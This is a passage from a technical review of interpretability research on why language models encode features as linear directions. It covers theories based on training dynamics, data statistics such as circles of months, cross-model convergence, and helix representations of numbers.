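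The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the weak activations matter. In a Qwen model that activates only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token, removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that many need a larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token grows about twentyfold. This qualifies the claim that few neurons matter at a time, but it doesn't test whether each neuron has a single job.

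*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to mix unrelated topics when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

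They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. We would expect this from the additive residual stream, because many later layers can read a vector that one layer writes, and reading it is easiest if all the layers use the same code.

None of this directly shows that the elementwise nonlinearity causes features to line up with neurons. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. The architecture evidently matters, but the changes were meant to help deep layers learn, so better training may be the immediate cause. The next section describes experiments that vary the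 activation function.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so later layers have to handle interference even if each neuron has a single, understandable function.

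## How the training objective and gradient descent can produce linear features

A network starts with random weights, so any feature that a linear readout can use has to develop during training. Language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. Many different networks can predict well by this measure, and gradient descent helps determine which of them training produces.

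### Matching log-odds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Jiang and colleagues, analyses a simplified language in which each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. "Queen", for example, is royal and female. A text fixes some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. As before, the probability that the model gives word *y* after text *x* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)).

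Suppose gender is independent of all other concepts, and the next word is female 60% of the time. After any text that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" should be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and so should those of "woman" against "man". Since the log-odds are dot products,

λ(*x*)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ(*x*)·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) = 0.405

for all such texts. The two word differences are therefore equal, except perhaps in directions perpendicular to all of these text vectors.

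That exception can be large. If both genders are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, both differences are perpendicular to all of these text vectors, and the argument does not determine their directions. The log-odds also have to match for words that the text has practically ruled out, such as "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", even though a mistake there hardly affects the loss. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent, and their simulations produced linear features even when it did not hold.

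### What gradient descent adds

To explain those cases, they look at texts that do determine the next word's gender. After a text that requires a female word, "king" should have probability zero. A softmax can't output exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the log-odds of "queen" over "king".

Let *a* be the vector of a text that requires a female word, *b* that of a text that requires a male one, and *v* the difference γ(queen) − γ(king). The relevant part of the loss is roughly

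exp(−*a*·*v*) + exp(*b*·*v*).

If *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, −1), this equals exp(−*v*₁) + exp(−*v*₂). Any direction with two positive coordinates brings the loss to zero if *v* becomes long enough, so the loss alone doesn't single out a direction. But under gradient descent with very small steps, each coordinate *vᵢ* grows at the rate exp(−*vᵢ*), so the smaller one catches up. Two word differences that start out perpendicular become almost parallel:

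| Training time | "queen" − "king" | "woman" − "man" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 10 | (3.40, 2.40) | (2.40, 3.40) | 0.94 |
| 100 | (4.79, 4.62) | (4.62, 4.79) | 0.999 |

In general, *v* converges to the max-margin direction, which is the direction that maximizes the smaller of *a*·*v* and −*b*·*v* when the length of *v* is fixed. This direction depends only on *a* and *b*, so it is the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender.

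In a real model, the text vectors also change during training. Jiang and colleagues prove that *a* − *b* then converges to the same direction as the word differences if the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, as random vectors in many dimensions roughly do. The probe and the steering vector for gender would then point the same way, although the loss alone doesn't require this.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine similarity of a concept's difference vectors was between 0.971 and 0.997. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, gave similar results.

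Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear representations are not specific to an architecture. Their simulations partly support this, because the vectors were entries in a table, with no hidden layers to shape them. But every version of their model computes log-odds as a dot product, which is a linear readout. The training data also matter. In an example with three concepts, the direction for the second concept depended on the value of the first until the training data included more kinds of context.

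Jiang and colleagues also checked the predicted alignment in LLaMA-2-7B. They averaged the differences between text vectors for sentences and their translations, and compared the result with word differences for 27 concepts. For example, the French–Spanish text difference was most similar to the word differences for related concepts. The similarities were much lower than in the simulations, which they attribute to the complexity of natural language. The check doesn't establish that gradient descent is the cause, because that would require a comparison with a model that reached similar predictions by another procedure.

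### Which features the loss favours

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a rule for which features become linearly readable. It assumes a fixed dictionary of candidate features, called interactions, and a hidden layer too small to hold them all. Under these assumptions, training on cross-entropy favours candidates that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token.

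If the candidate features are orthogonal, each one's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. On made-up scales, a feature present in 50% of texts with a usefulness of 1 would score 0.5, and so would come before one present in 5% of texts with a usefulness of 8, which would score 0.4. In the general case, the theory identifies a subspace after whitening, a rescaling that removes correlations. It doesn't rank individual features, because many sets of features can span the same subspace.

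The directions the theory identified were the most linearly readable in synthetic tasks, purpose-trained transformers and pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they also worked best for steering.

This rule might explain why a network would give language and tense their own directions but wouldn't give one to "French or past tense, but not both". Once we know the language and the tense, the combination probably helps little in predicting the next word. Linear updates could not explain this difference. But the dictionary determines in advance what can count as a feature, so the rule can't explain why those candidates are the right ones.

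### Do the predictions determine the features?

Some theories don't model gradient descent and consider only networks that already make the best possible predictions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes one such result for classifiers. If latent variables generate each image, all of them matter for the classification task, and the map from latents to activations is invertible, then the activations of an optimal classifier are a linear function of the latents.

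A simple case shows where the linearity comes from. Suppose the true probability of class *k* is proportional to exp(*mₖ*·*z*), where *z* is the list of latents, and the network computes it as proportional to exp(*wₖ*·*h*(*z*)), where *h*(*z*) is the last layer's activation vector. If the network's predictions are correct, then

(*wₖ* − *w*₀)·*h*(*z*) = (*mₖ* − *m*₀)·*z* for every class *k*.

With enough different classes, we can solve these equations for *h*(*z*), which gives a matrix times *z*. The derivation assumes that the log-odds are linear in the latents. If they were linear in the cubes of the latents instead, the activations would be too. As in the LeJEPA theorem, the result depends on the world having a form that suits the network.

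Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the result with one picture of an elephant and one of a pink ball. The sum of a vision model's activations for the two pictures was similar to its activations for a picture of both. In ten more examples, the effect was statistically significant for activations but not for pixels. Lee and colleagues describe another test, in which linear decoders did better than chance at predicting properties such as an object's size or position from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers. They object that such tests depend on assumptions about the latents that are hard to justify beyond one dataset.

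*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) examines how much two language models with identical predictions can differ in their last layer. Earlier results showed that if two such models have the same number of dimensions, and their text vectors and the differences between their word vectors both span the whole space, an invertible matrix maps one model's text vectors to the other's. If the differences between word vectors don't span the space, part of each text vector has no effect on the predictions and can differ nonlinearly between models. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties still hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that a linear probe can identify which texts would lead the model to answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?"

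For such properties, it doesn't matter how training reached the predictions. The result about gradient descent is consistent with this because it concerns probabilities of zero, which no softmax model with finite vectors can output. No model therefore has exactly the right predictions, and gradient descent determines the direction in which the vectors grow as the predictions approach the right ones. Gradient descent can also determine how close to parallel two directions are when they are not exactly parallel, because an invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel but can change all other angles.

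### A formula for partly shared directions

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how parallel the directions become. Their inputs are red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, which vary in two concepts, shape and colour. To compute the abstraction score α for shape, they subtract the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares, do the same for the blue shapes, and take the cosine similarity between the two difference vectors.

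The score measures how well a probe transfers to a new context. Suppose the blue squares and circles are four standard deviations apart, and we train a shape probe only on red examples. By their approximation, its error rate on blue examples is 2% if α = 1, 12% if α = 0.6 and 50% if α = 0. A probe trained on both colours can do well even if α = 0, so the shape may be linearly readable despite a low score.

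Let *s* be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activation vector for each class is then

*μ* + *sS* + *cC* + *scM*,

where *μ*, *S*, *C* and *M* are fixed vectors. The product *sc* is +1 for red squares and blue circles, and −1 otherwise. It mixes the concepts in the same way as a disc's colour in Othello mixes whose disc it is with whose turn it is. The shape difference is 2(*S* + *M*) for red and 2(*S* − *M*) for blue, so if *S* and *M* are perpendicular,

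α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖*M*‖²/‖*S*‖².

Yang and colleagues define the same ratio for the inputs, ν*x*, and for the training targets, ν*y*. They then study a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, trained on squared error. They assume that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden layer, with a penalty on large readout weights. After unlimited training, the hidden layer's score is

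α∞ = (1 − √(ν*x*·ν*y*)) / (1 + √(ν*x*·ν*y*)).

| ν*x* (inputs) | ν*y* (targets) | α of the inputs | α of the targets | α∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.6 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

In the first row, √(0.25·0.25) = 0.25 and α∞ = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If ν*y* = 0, as when the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, α∞ is 1 even if the inputs mix the concepts heavily. But in the last row, a small amount of mixing in the targets lowers α∞ from 1 to 0.67.

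The square root comes from the learning dynamics. Let *q* be the strength of a pattern, such as *s* or *sc*, in the hidden layer, and let *x* and *y* be its strengths in the inputs and targets. Yang and colleagues show that

d*q*/d*t* = 2γ*qxy*/(1 + γ*q*)²,

where γ is larger if the penalty on the readout is weaker. When *q* is large, this is approximately 2*xy*/(γ*q*), so *q*² grows in proportion to *xy*, and *q* in proportion to √(*xy*). The ratio of the strengths of *sc* and *s* therefore tends to √(ν*x*·ν*y*).

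The predictions alone don't determine α, because the readout can compensate for stretching the hidden layer along *M*. The formula gives the value that this training procedure reaches.

The theory is limited because its network has no nonlinear functions, so the network can only strengthen or weaken patterns that are already linear in the input. It can't compute a feature that isn't a weighted sum of the inputs, which a real network must do to recognise French.

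### Initialisation and depth

While *q* is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2γ*xy*. If ν*x* = ν*y* = 0.25, the rate for *sc* is a sixteenth of the rate for *s*, so shape quickly dominates and α rises close to 1. If the weights start very small, *sc* takes roughly 16 times as long as *s* to become strong, and α falls towards 0.6 only after that.

The time spent near 1 grows logarithmically, without limit, as the initial weights shrink. A network with small initial weights can therefore look perfectly linear when training stops, even though α∞ is well below 1. With very large initial weights, a network that starts below α∞ hardly rises above it.

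Depth changes the exponents in the formula. For a network with *L* hidden layers in which each pattern grows by an equal factor in every layer, the result of Yang and colleagues is equivalent to replacing √(ν*x*·ν*y*) with

ν*x*^(1/(*L*+1)) · ν*y*^(*L*/(*L*+1)).

So the data determine ν*x* and ν*y*, while the network determines how much each affects the score. With more layers, the targets matter more and the inputs less. If ν*x* = 4 and ν*y* = 0.01, as in the last row of the table, α∞ in the last hidden layer is 0.67 with one hidden layer, 0.91 with three and 0.96 with seven. As more layers are added, it approaches 0.98, the score of the targets. If the targets mix the concepts more than the inputs do, the formula implies that adding layers lowers the score. This could happen in next-token prediction, where the target is a randomly drawn token.

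Yang and colleagues tested these predictions by training small convolutional networks on images of coloured shapes. Networks with larger initial weights reached a lower peak score during training. Deeper networks ended with higher scores, and within an eight-layer network the score rose from layer to layer. These networks had nonlinear layers and an ordinary readout, so the qualitative predictions seem to hold outside the simplified setting.

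### Activation functions

Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. With erf, an S-shaped activation function, the results resemble those of the linear network. With ReLU, they depend more on the inputs and less on the targets.

The difference is greatest when the targets are perfectly clean. A linear network then reaches α∞ = 1 for any inputs. In a symmetric case with equally strong shape and colour, a ReLU network reaches it only if ν*x* is at most 1. As ν*x* grows without limit, α∞ falls to −1, so the direction from circle to square for red objects is the opposite of the one for blue objects. A network with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, can reach α∞ = 1 with more mixing. With a slope of 0.5, it does so for ν*x* up to 9. The same data and targets can therefore lead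 to different linear features in networks that differ only in their activation function. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi had already observed in 2024 that networks with the S-shaped function tanh often have higher abstraction scores than ReLU networks.

These results concern the weighted sums that enter the activation function. Yang and colleagues also proved that applying erf or leaky ReLU to these sums cannot increase the absolute value of α. This suggests that removing an activation function from a trained network might make its directions more consistent.

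They tried this in two transformers that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the proof does not cover. They replaced GELU with the identity function in the feed-forward block just before the activations they measured:

- In the vision model DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer.
- In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, they measured 18 concepts such as English versus Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". The score rose for all 18. Linear probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average.

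The probes improve only slightly, but they do so consistently. The experiment changes a network after training, so it tests how the activation function affects existing directions, not whether training without that function would produce better ones.

### The last-layer problem

The softmax results assume that the activations go straight into the output matrix, so they cover only the last layer. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves a similar result for next-token prediction. It acknowledges this limit and adds that linear representations in middle layers may weaken or change before the output.

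Lee and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because researchers usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. In the studies they review, probes and steering for sentiment work best in middle layers, and probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through the network. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as refusal, sycophancy and hallucination worked best at layer 15. The nonlinear representations in their survey, by contrast, were most often in the last layer.

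A feature may fade near the output partly because the last layer's activations at each position affect only the prediction of the next token. Attention at later positions reads the activations of earlier layers, so a feature that helps predict many later words, such as the sentiment of a review, has to be available before the last layer. In the RRXOR experiment, the transformer also had information about later bits that its final layer did not fully preserve. The last layer's limited role does not explain why features are linear in the middle layers. For that we still need the architectural argument that later layers can use linear features with less computation. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that an existing explanation of why middle layers give better representations in general does not explain linearity.

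Steering experiments are harder to interpret, because steering may work better at a middle layer than at the last layer even if the feature is equally linear at both. A vector added at the last layer changes the log-odds between any two words by the same amount in every text, apart from the effect of normalisation. When the vector is added at a middle layer, later layers can adapt its effect to the context.

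Yang and colleagues have the only theory here that makes predictions for middle layers. In their deep linear network, arctanh α changes by equal amounts from layer to layer, starting from the inputs. With ν*x* = 4, ν*y* = 0.01 and three hidden layers, α is −0.6 for the inputs and 0.06, 0.67 and 0.91 for the hidden layers. This agrees with DINOv3, where the score rises through the layers, but the theory can't produce a peak in the middle, because α must either rise or fall throughout.

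The peak in language models might still be compatible with the theory, since most of the experiments measured probe accuracy or steering, not α. To find out, we could measure α in every layer for the features whose probes work best in the middle layers. If α also peaks in the middle layers, the theory is wrong about language models. If α keeps rising while the probes get worse, the last layers weaken these features without making them less linear.

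## How the statistics of the data shape which features are linear

Theories of training take the statistics of the data as given, but those statistics may themselves explain which features become linear. This version of the view that linear representations come from the world starts from counts of which words occur near each other, so it doesn't need to model training dynamics.

### Word analogies

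In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Models such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from co-occurrence alone. Roughly, they choose a vector *wᵢ* for each word and a second vector *cⱼ* for each word as context, so that

*wᵢ*·*cⱼ* ≈ ln( *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)) ).

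Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and the right side is their pointwise mutual information.

Suppose "dress" is four times as likely to occur near "queen" as near "king", and also four times as likely near "woman" as near "man". Then the vector differences queen − king and woman − man both have a dot product of ln 4 = 1.39 with the context vector for "dress". If the ratios also match for every other context word, and the context vectors span the space, the two differences are equal. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar 2025 result that analogies work when weakly correlated yes-or-no attributes, such as gender and royalty, drive the co-occurrences.

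Many relations change the surrounding words less uniformly, which may be why GloVe did much worse on the larger of the two analogy tests that Lee and colleagues compare.

### How often a fact appears

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a similar dependence on the data in transformers. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. In "Miles Davis plays the", the model has to get from the activations *s* for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer to the final activations *o*, which predict "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues approximated this step by

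*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

with the same *W* and *b* for every musician. They computed *W* by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples and then rescaling.

The main measure was causality, the share of cases in which an edit based on *W* makes the model give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Across relations, causality correlated with how often the subject and object co-occurred in the training data (0.82) more strongly than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Frequent relations such as country–capital tend to have a good linear approximation, while rare ones such as company–CEO tend not to.

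Causality averaged above 0.9 once a relation's pairs co-occurred in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues also checked earlier stages of training in the OLMo models. Relations that had already passed the threshold were very likely to be linear even then, so training time alone doesn't explain the effect.

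The evidence is correlational. Country–capital and company–CEO differ in more than frequency (companies replace their CEOs, for example). Models also know frequent facts better, and causality had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. But OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although causality was only 44% and the pairs co-occurred just 21 times on average. The model must recall these facts in a way that a single matrix doesn't capture. To show that frequency is the cause, researchers would have to train models on the same text with only the number of co-occurrences changed.

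### From shift symmetry to circles

Counts can also determine how related words are arranged. Karkada and colleagues start from the matrix

*Mᵢⱼ* = (*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)) / (½(*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))),

which is close to the pointwise mutual information. To a good approximation, word2vec gives each word one coordinate per leading eigenvector of *M*, scaled by the square root of the size of the eigenvalue.

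In the case of the months, the co-occurrence of two months depends mainly on how far apart they are. January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. If this holds exactly, *Mᵢⱼ* = *C*(*i* − *j*) for some function *C*, with distances counted around the year. Multiplying *M* by a wave with *k* cycles per year gives

Σⱼ *C*(*i* − *j*) cos(2π*kj*/12) = λₖ cos(2π*ki*/12), where λₖ = Σ_*d* *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12).

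The sine terms cancel because *C*(*d*) = *C*(−*d*). The same calculation works for sines, so the waves are eigenvectors of *M* for any *C*.

The function *C* determines which waves come first. As an example, let *C* be 1 for a month with itself and halve with each month of distance:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
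| 4 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Centring removes the constant, which leaves the cosine and sine with one cycle per year as the leading pair. The months therefore form a circle in calendar order when plotted on the first two principal components.

These waves are also the Koopman eigenfunctions of the pointer with twelve positions. Its Koopman operator *K* shifts every function by one step, and *M* commutes with it because shifting both months leaves the entries of *M* unchanged. If *Kv* = μ*v*, then *K*(*Mv*) = *M*(*Kv*) = μ*Mv*. The twelve eigenvalues of *K* are all different, so *Mv* must be a multiple of *v*. We therefore can't tell from a circle of months whether a network learned that one month follows another or only which months appear together.

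The statistics determine which circle the positions lie on, which the dynamics did not. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) give an example from music in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. Moving a chord up a semitone twelve times brings it back to its starting point, just as moving forward twelve months brings you back to the same month. But in 371 Bach chorales, the leading circle has five cycles instead of one, so a semitone is a turn of 150 degrees, while a fifth (seven semitones) is a turn of only 30 degrees in the other direction. This is the circle of fifths from music theory, and it reflects which chords composers put near each other.

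### How well the symmetry holds

Storan and colleagues checked the symmetry in 17 million words of Wikipedia. When they replaced each pair's entry in *M* with the average for pairs equally far apart, 87% of the variance remained. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones. Shuffling the labels reduced this to 0.35. Karkada and colleagues found similar circles in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

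Years don't form a cycle, and their vectors lie on an open, rippled curve. The curve has kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily that the symmetry breaks. A linear probe can still recover the year, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Ten frequencies explain 94% of the variance of position even for a cycle cut open at one point, where the position jumps from the end back to the start.

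In one experiment, Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics directly. They set all the entries of *M* for pairs of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

The proposed explanation is the season, a hidden variable that affects many words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words that depend on the season, while the experiment changes only 144 entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is better evidence for a source in the world than the circle itself, since the seasons affect many words besides the names of months.

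The theory's proofs cover word vectors, not transformers, and Storan and colleagues note that many families of words have no such symmetry. The theory also doesn't explain linearity on its own. Word2vec fits dot products, which builds in the assumption that co-occurrence is linear in each word's vector. And if the twelve month vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any function of the month to them. The statistics do explain why the slow waves get the leading directions, and so remain when the vectors have few dimensions.

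### Compression and the task

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that the available space matters too. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of which words occur in a passage and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. In a small test with twelve cyclically correlated features, the result depended on the size of the hidden layer:

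| Hidden dimensions | Arrangement of the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | All perpendicular |

The correlations were the same each time. When the features are arranged in a circle, they overlap, but the interference is useful because it comes from features that tend to occur together. On real text, for example, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When the features are arranged in opposite pairs, the ReLU has to remove the interference.

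Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours the first solution. Projecting onto the *m* strongest patterns of correlation requires a total squared weight of only *m*, while giving each of *n* words a direction of length 1 requires *n*. In larger autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text, clusters of related words faded as the hidden layer grew and reappeared with weight decay. But the encoder was a matrix in every case, so each word had a direction by construction, and the data and training only determined how those directions were arranged.

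Similar structure can arise without correlations in the input. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of US cities to report the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. Linear probes still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an *R*² of 0.98. When Prieto and colleagues removed everything from the embedding except the directions for the coordinates, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Here the map came from the task, as the circles do in modular addition. The structure of the world can therefore reach a network through the training target as well as through word counts.

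### Do different models agree?

If linear features come from the data, models with different designs should learn the same ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge to a shared model of reality, even if one model trains on images and another on text.

The usual test uses 1,024 captioned images. For each image, researchers find the ten nearest images in a vision model's activation space and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's. The score is the average share of neighbours that match, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

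In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that different models' representations align because they linearly encode the same attributes of the same objects. They trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from models with up to 4 billion parameters. The sparse features usually matched better across models than the original activations did, especially between images and text. Representations from language models and text-embedding models also aligned better for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if rare words have noisier representations.

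They doubt the simpler explanation that all models learn the same matrix of pointwise mutual information. The matrix may differ between datasets, and a model with a few thousand dimensions can reproduce it only if it has approximately low rank. They know of no evidence that it does. It is also unclear why language models in general should learn this matrix.

Researchers still dispute how similar the models' representations are. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both models because nothing closer is available. In a large set, its nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

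Keeping the number of neighbours at ten as the set grows makes the test stricter, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to this. Koepke and colleagues also found stable scores when the number of neighbours grew with the set. But pairs of models trained on the same type of data kept their agreement under the stricter test, so the difference between images and text is real. Image and text models share broad categories much more than fine detail.

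Whether better models agree more depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovered the trend with detailed, human-written captions. With these captions, agreement had a correlation of 0.66 with a language model's score on a general-knowledge test, but did not correlate significantly with mathematical reasoning. The neighbour score between vision and language models rose above 0.3, still well below the roughly 0.5 that models of the same type reach. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also finds that correcting for differences between captions of the same scene changes which models appear to agree best.

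Researchers also disagree about what the models share. After correcting for model size, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that more capable models still agree more on which inputs are neighbours, but that the growth in overall similarity largely disappears. *From Plato to Aristotle* treats the second finding as unsettled, because the trend in overall similarity stays positive under the original preprocessing.

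More basically, none of these scores measures whether features are linear. Two models can give inputs the same neighbours even if both represent every feature along a curve. The sparse autoencoder results are more relevant, but a sparse autoencoder always describes activations as sums of directions, so it can't measure how much of the shared structure is nonlinear. Most of the models are also transformers trained by gradient descent, with linear maps throughout, so the architectural explanation predicts their agreement too.

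### Reality or human data?

Critics of the Platonic hypothesis accept that models partly converge but dispute what they converge to. People took the photographs and wrote the text that the models train on, and both mostly cover objects and events on a human scale. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and captions mention what people find worth mentioning. Two models can therefore agree because their data share a human point of view. A defender can reply that more varied data, such as data from satellites or microscopes, would remove this bias. But people also chose what those instruments measure, and a model trained on all these data might learn separate descriptions for different scales instead of a single one.

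The examples in this section mostly favour the critics. The seasons exist without people, but dividing the year into twelve named months is a convention. The circle of fifths has some basis in acoustics, since notes a fifth apart sound good together, but it puts C next to G rather than C sharp, its neighbour in pitch.

Research on stars shows how much a model's representations depend on what people write. Storan and colleagues analysed the activations of the 123-billion-parameter model Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations, and found a sphere that matched positions in the sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. A weaker version appeared in the word statistics of four old star-gazing guides totalling only 131,000 words, which the researchers had chosen because their statistics reflected positions in the sky. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had practically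 no relation to position. The sphere represents the sky as seen from Earth, where two stars can look close together even if one is hundreds of light years farther away. The prompts asked about closeness in the sky, so a different question might produce a different arrangement.

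## Features that are circles, spirals or magnitudes

Months represented on a circle, or stars on a sphere, do not lie along a single direction, so they contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis if it requires every feature to be one-dimensional. Linear probes may still recover the position on the curve, and a matrix may still map each position to the next. The known counterexamples differ in how many of these properties they lack.

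### Weekdays and months

Two one-dimensional features, such as latitude and longitude, can be combined into a two-dimensional one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for features that don't split into simpler parts. They call a feature reducible if it can be rotated into two perpendicular parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because its cosine and sine constrain each other. For example, when the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0.

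"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for candidates by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century were among the 28 most irreducible.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in all the activations from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 questions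 correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can do calendar arithmetic.

These circles count against one-dimensional features, but they are consistent with the Koopman account. Two linear probes can read the cosine and sine of the angle around the circle, and moving forward one day is a rotation, which is linear. In Koopman theory, a cycle needs a cosine and sine pair like this one.

### Numbers on a helix

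Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100. They found that the activations for a number *a* are approximately a matrix times the list

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This shape is called a generalised helix because it goes round several circles while moving along a line. A number's position on the circle with period 10 depends only on its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 depends only on whether it is even.

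To test the fit in GPT-J, they took a prompt such as "*a*′ + *b* =", replaced the activations for *a*′ with fitted activations for *a*, and measured how much the logit of *a* + *b* rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activations, 6.13 with their first nine principal components and 3.09 with a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The helix did worse than the principal components when the task was to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), so it probably doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers.

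The helix poses little problem for the Koopman account. In a system that adds 1 to a number *a* at each step, the helix's circular coordinates rotate, and its remaining coordinate, *a* itself, becomes *a* + 1. Each coordinate's next value is therefore a weighted sum of the current coordinates and the constant 1, so the coordinates and the constant together form a closed set.

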